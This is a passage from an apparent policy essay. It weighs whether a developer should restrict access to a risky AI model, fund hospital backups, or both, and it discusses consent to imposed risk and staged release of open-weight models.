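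The developer can also both restrict access and fund backups. Together, these measures would prevent nearly 14 deaths a year, slightly fewer than the sum of their separate figures because either one alone would save some of the same patients. On these numbers, doing both is better than withholding the model unless the direct attack is considerably more likely than 1 in 10,000.

Some people would object to a developer releasing a dangerous model and paying for backups to compensate, because the hospital patients who benefit are not the people who would die in a direct attack, and nobody asked those people to accept the risk. This will not trouble someone who cares only about the total number of deaths, but anyone who thinks people have a right not to be exposed to such risks will want the developer to reduce the direct risk first, even if backups would save more lives for the same money.

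The order of decisions also matters when the evidence is weak. A developer can start with restricted access and widen it if tests and experience suggest that the direct attack is very unlikely. Tightening access later is harder, especially for an open-weight model. Hospitals can start work on backups immediately, whatever the developer decides.
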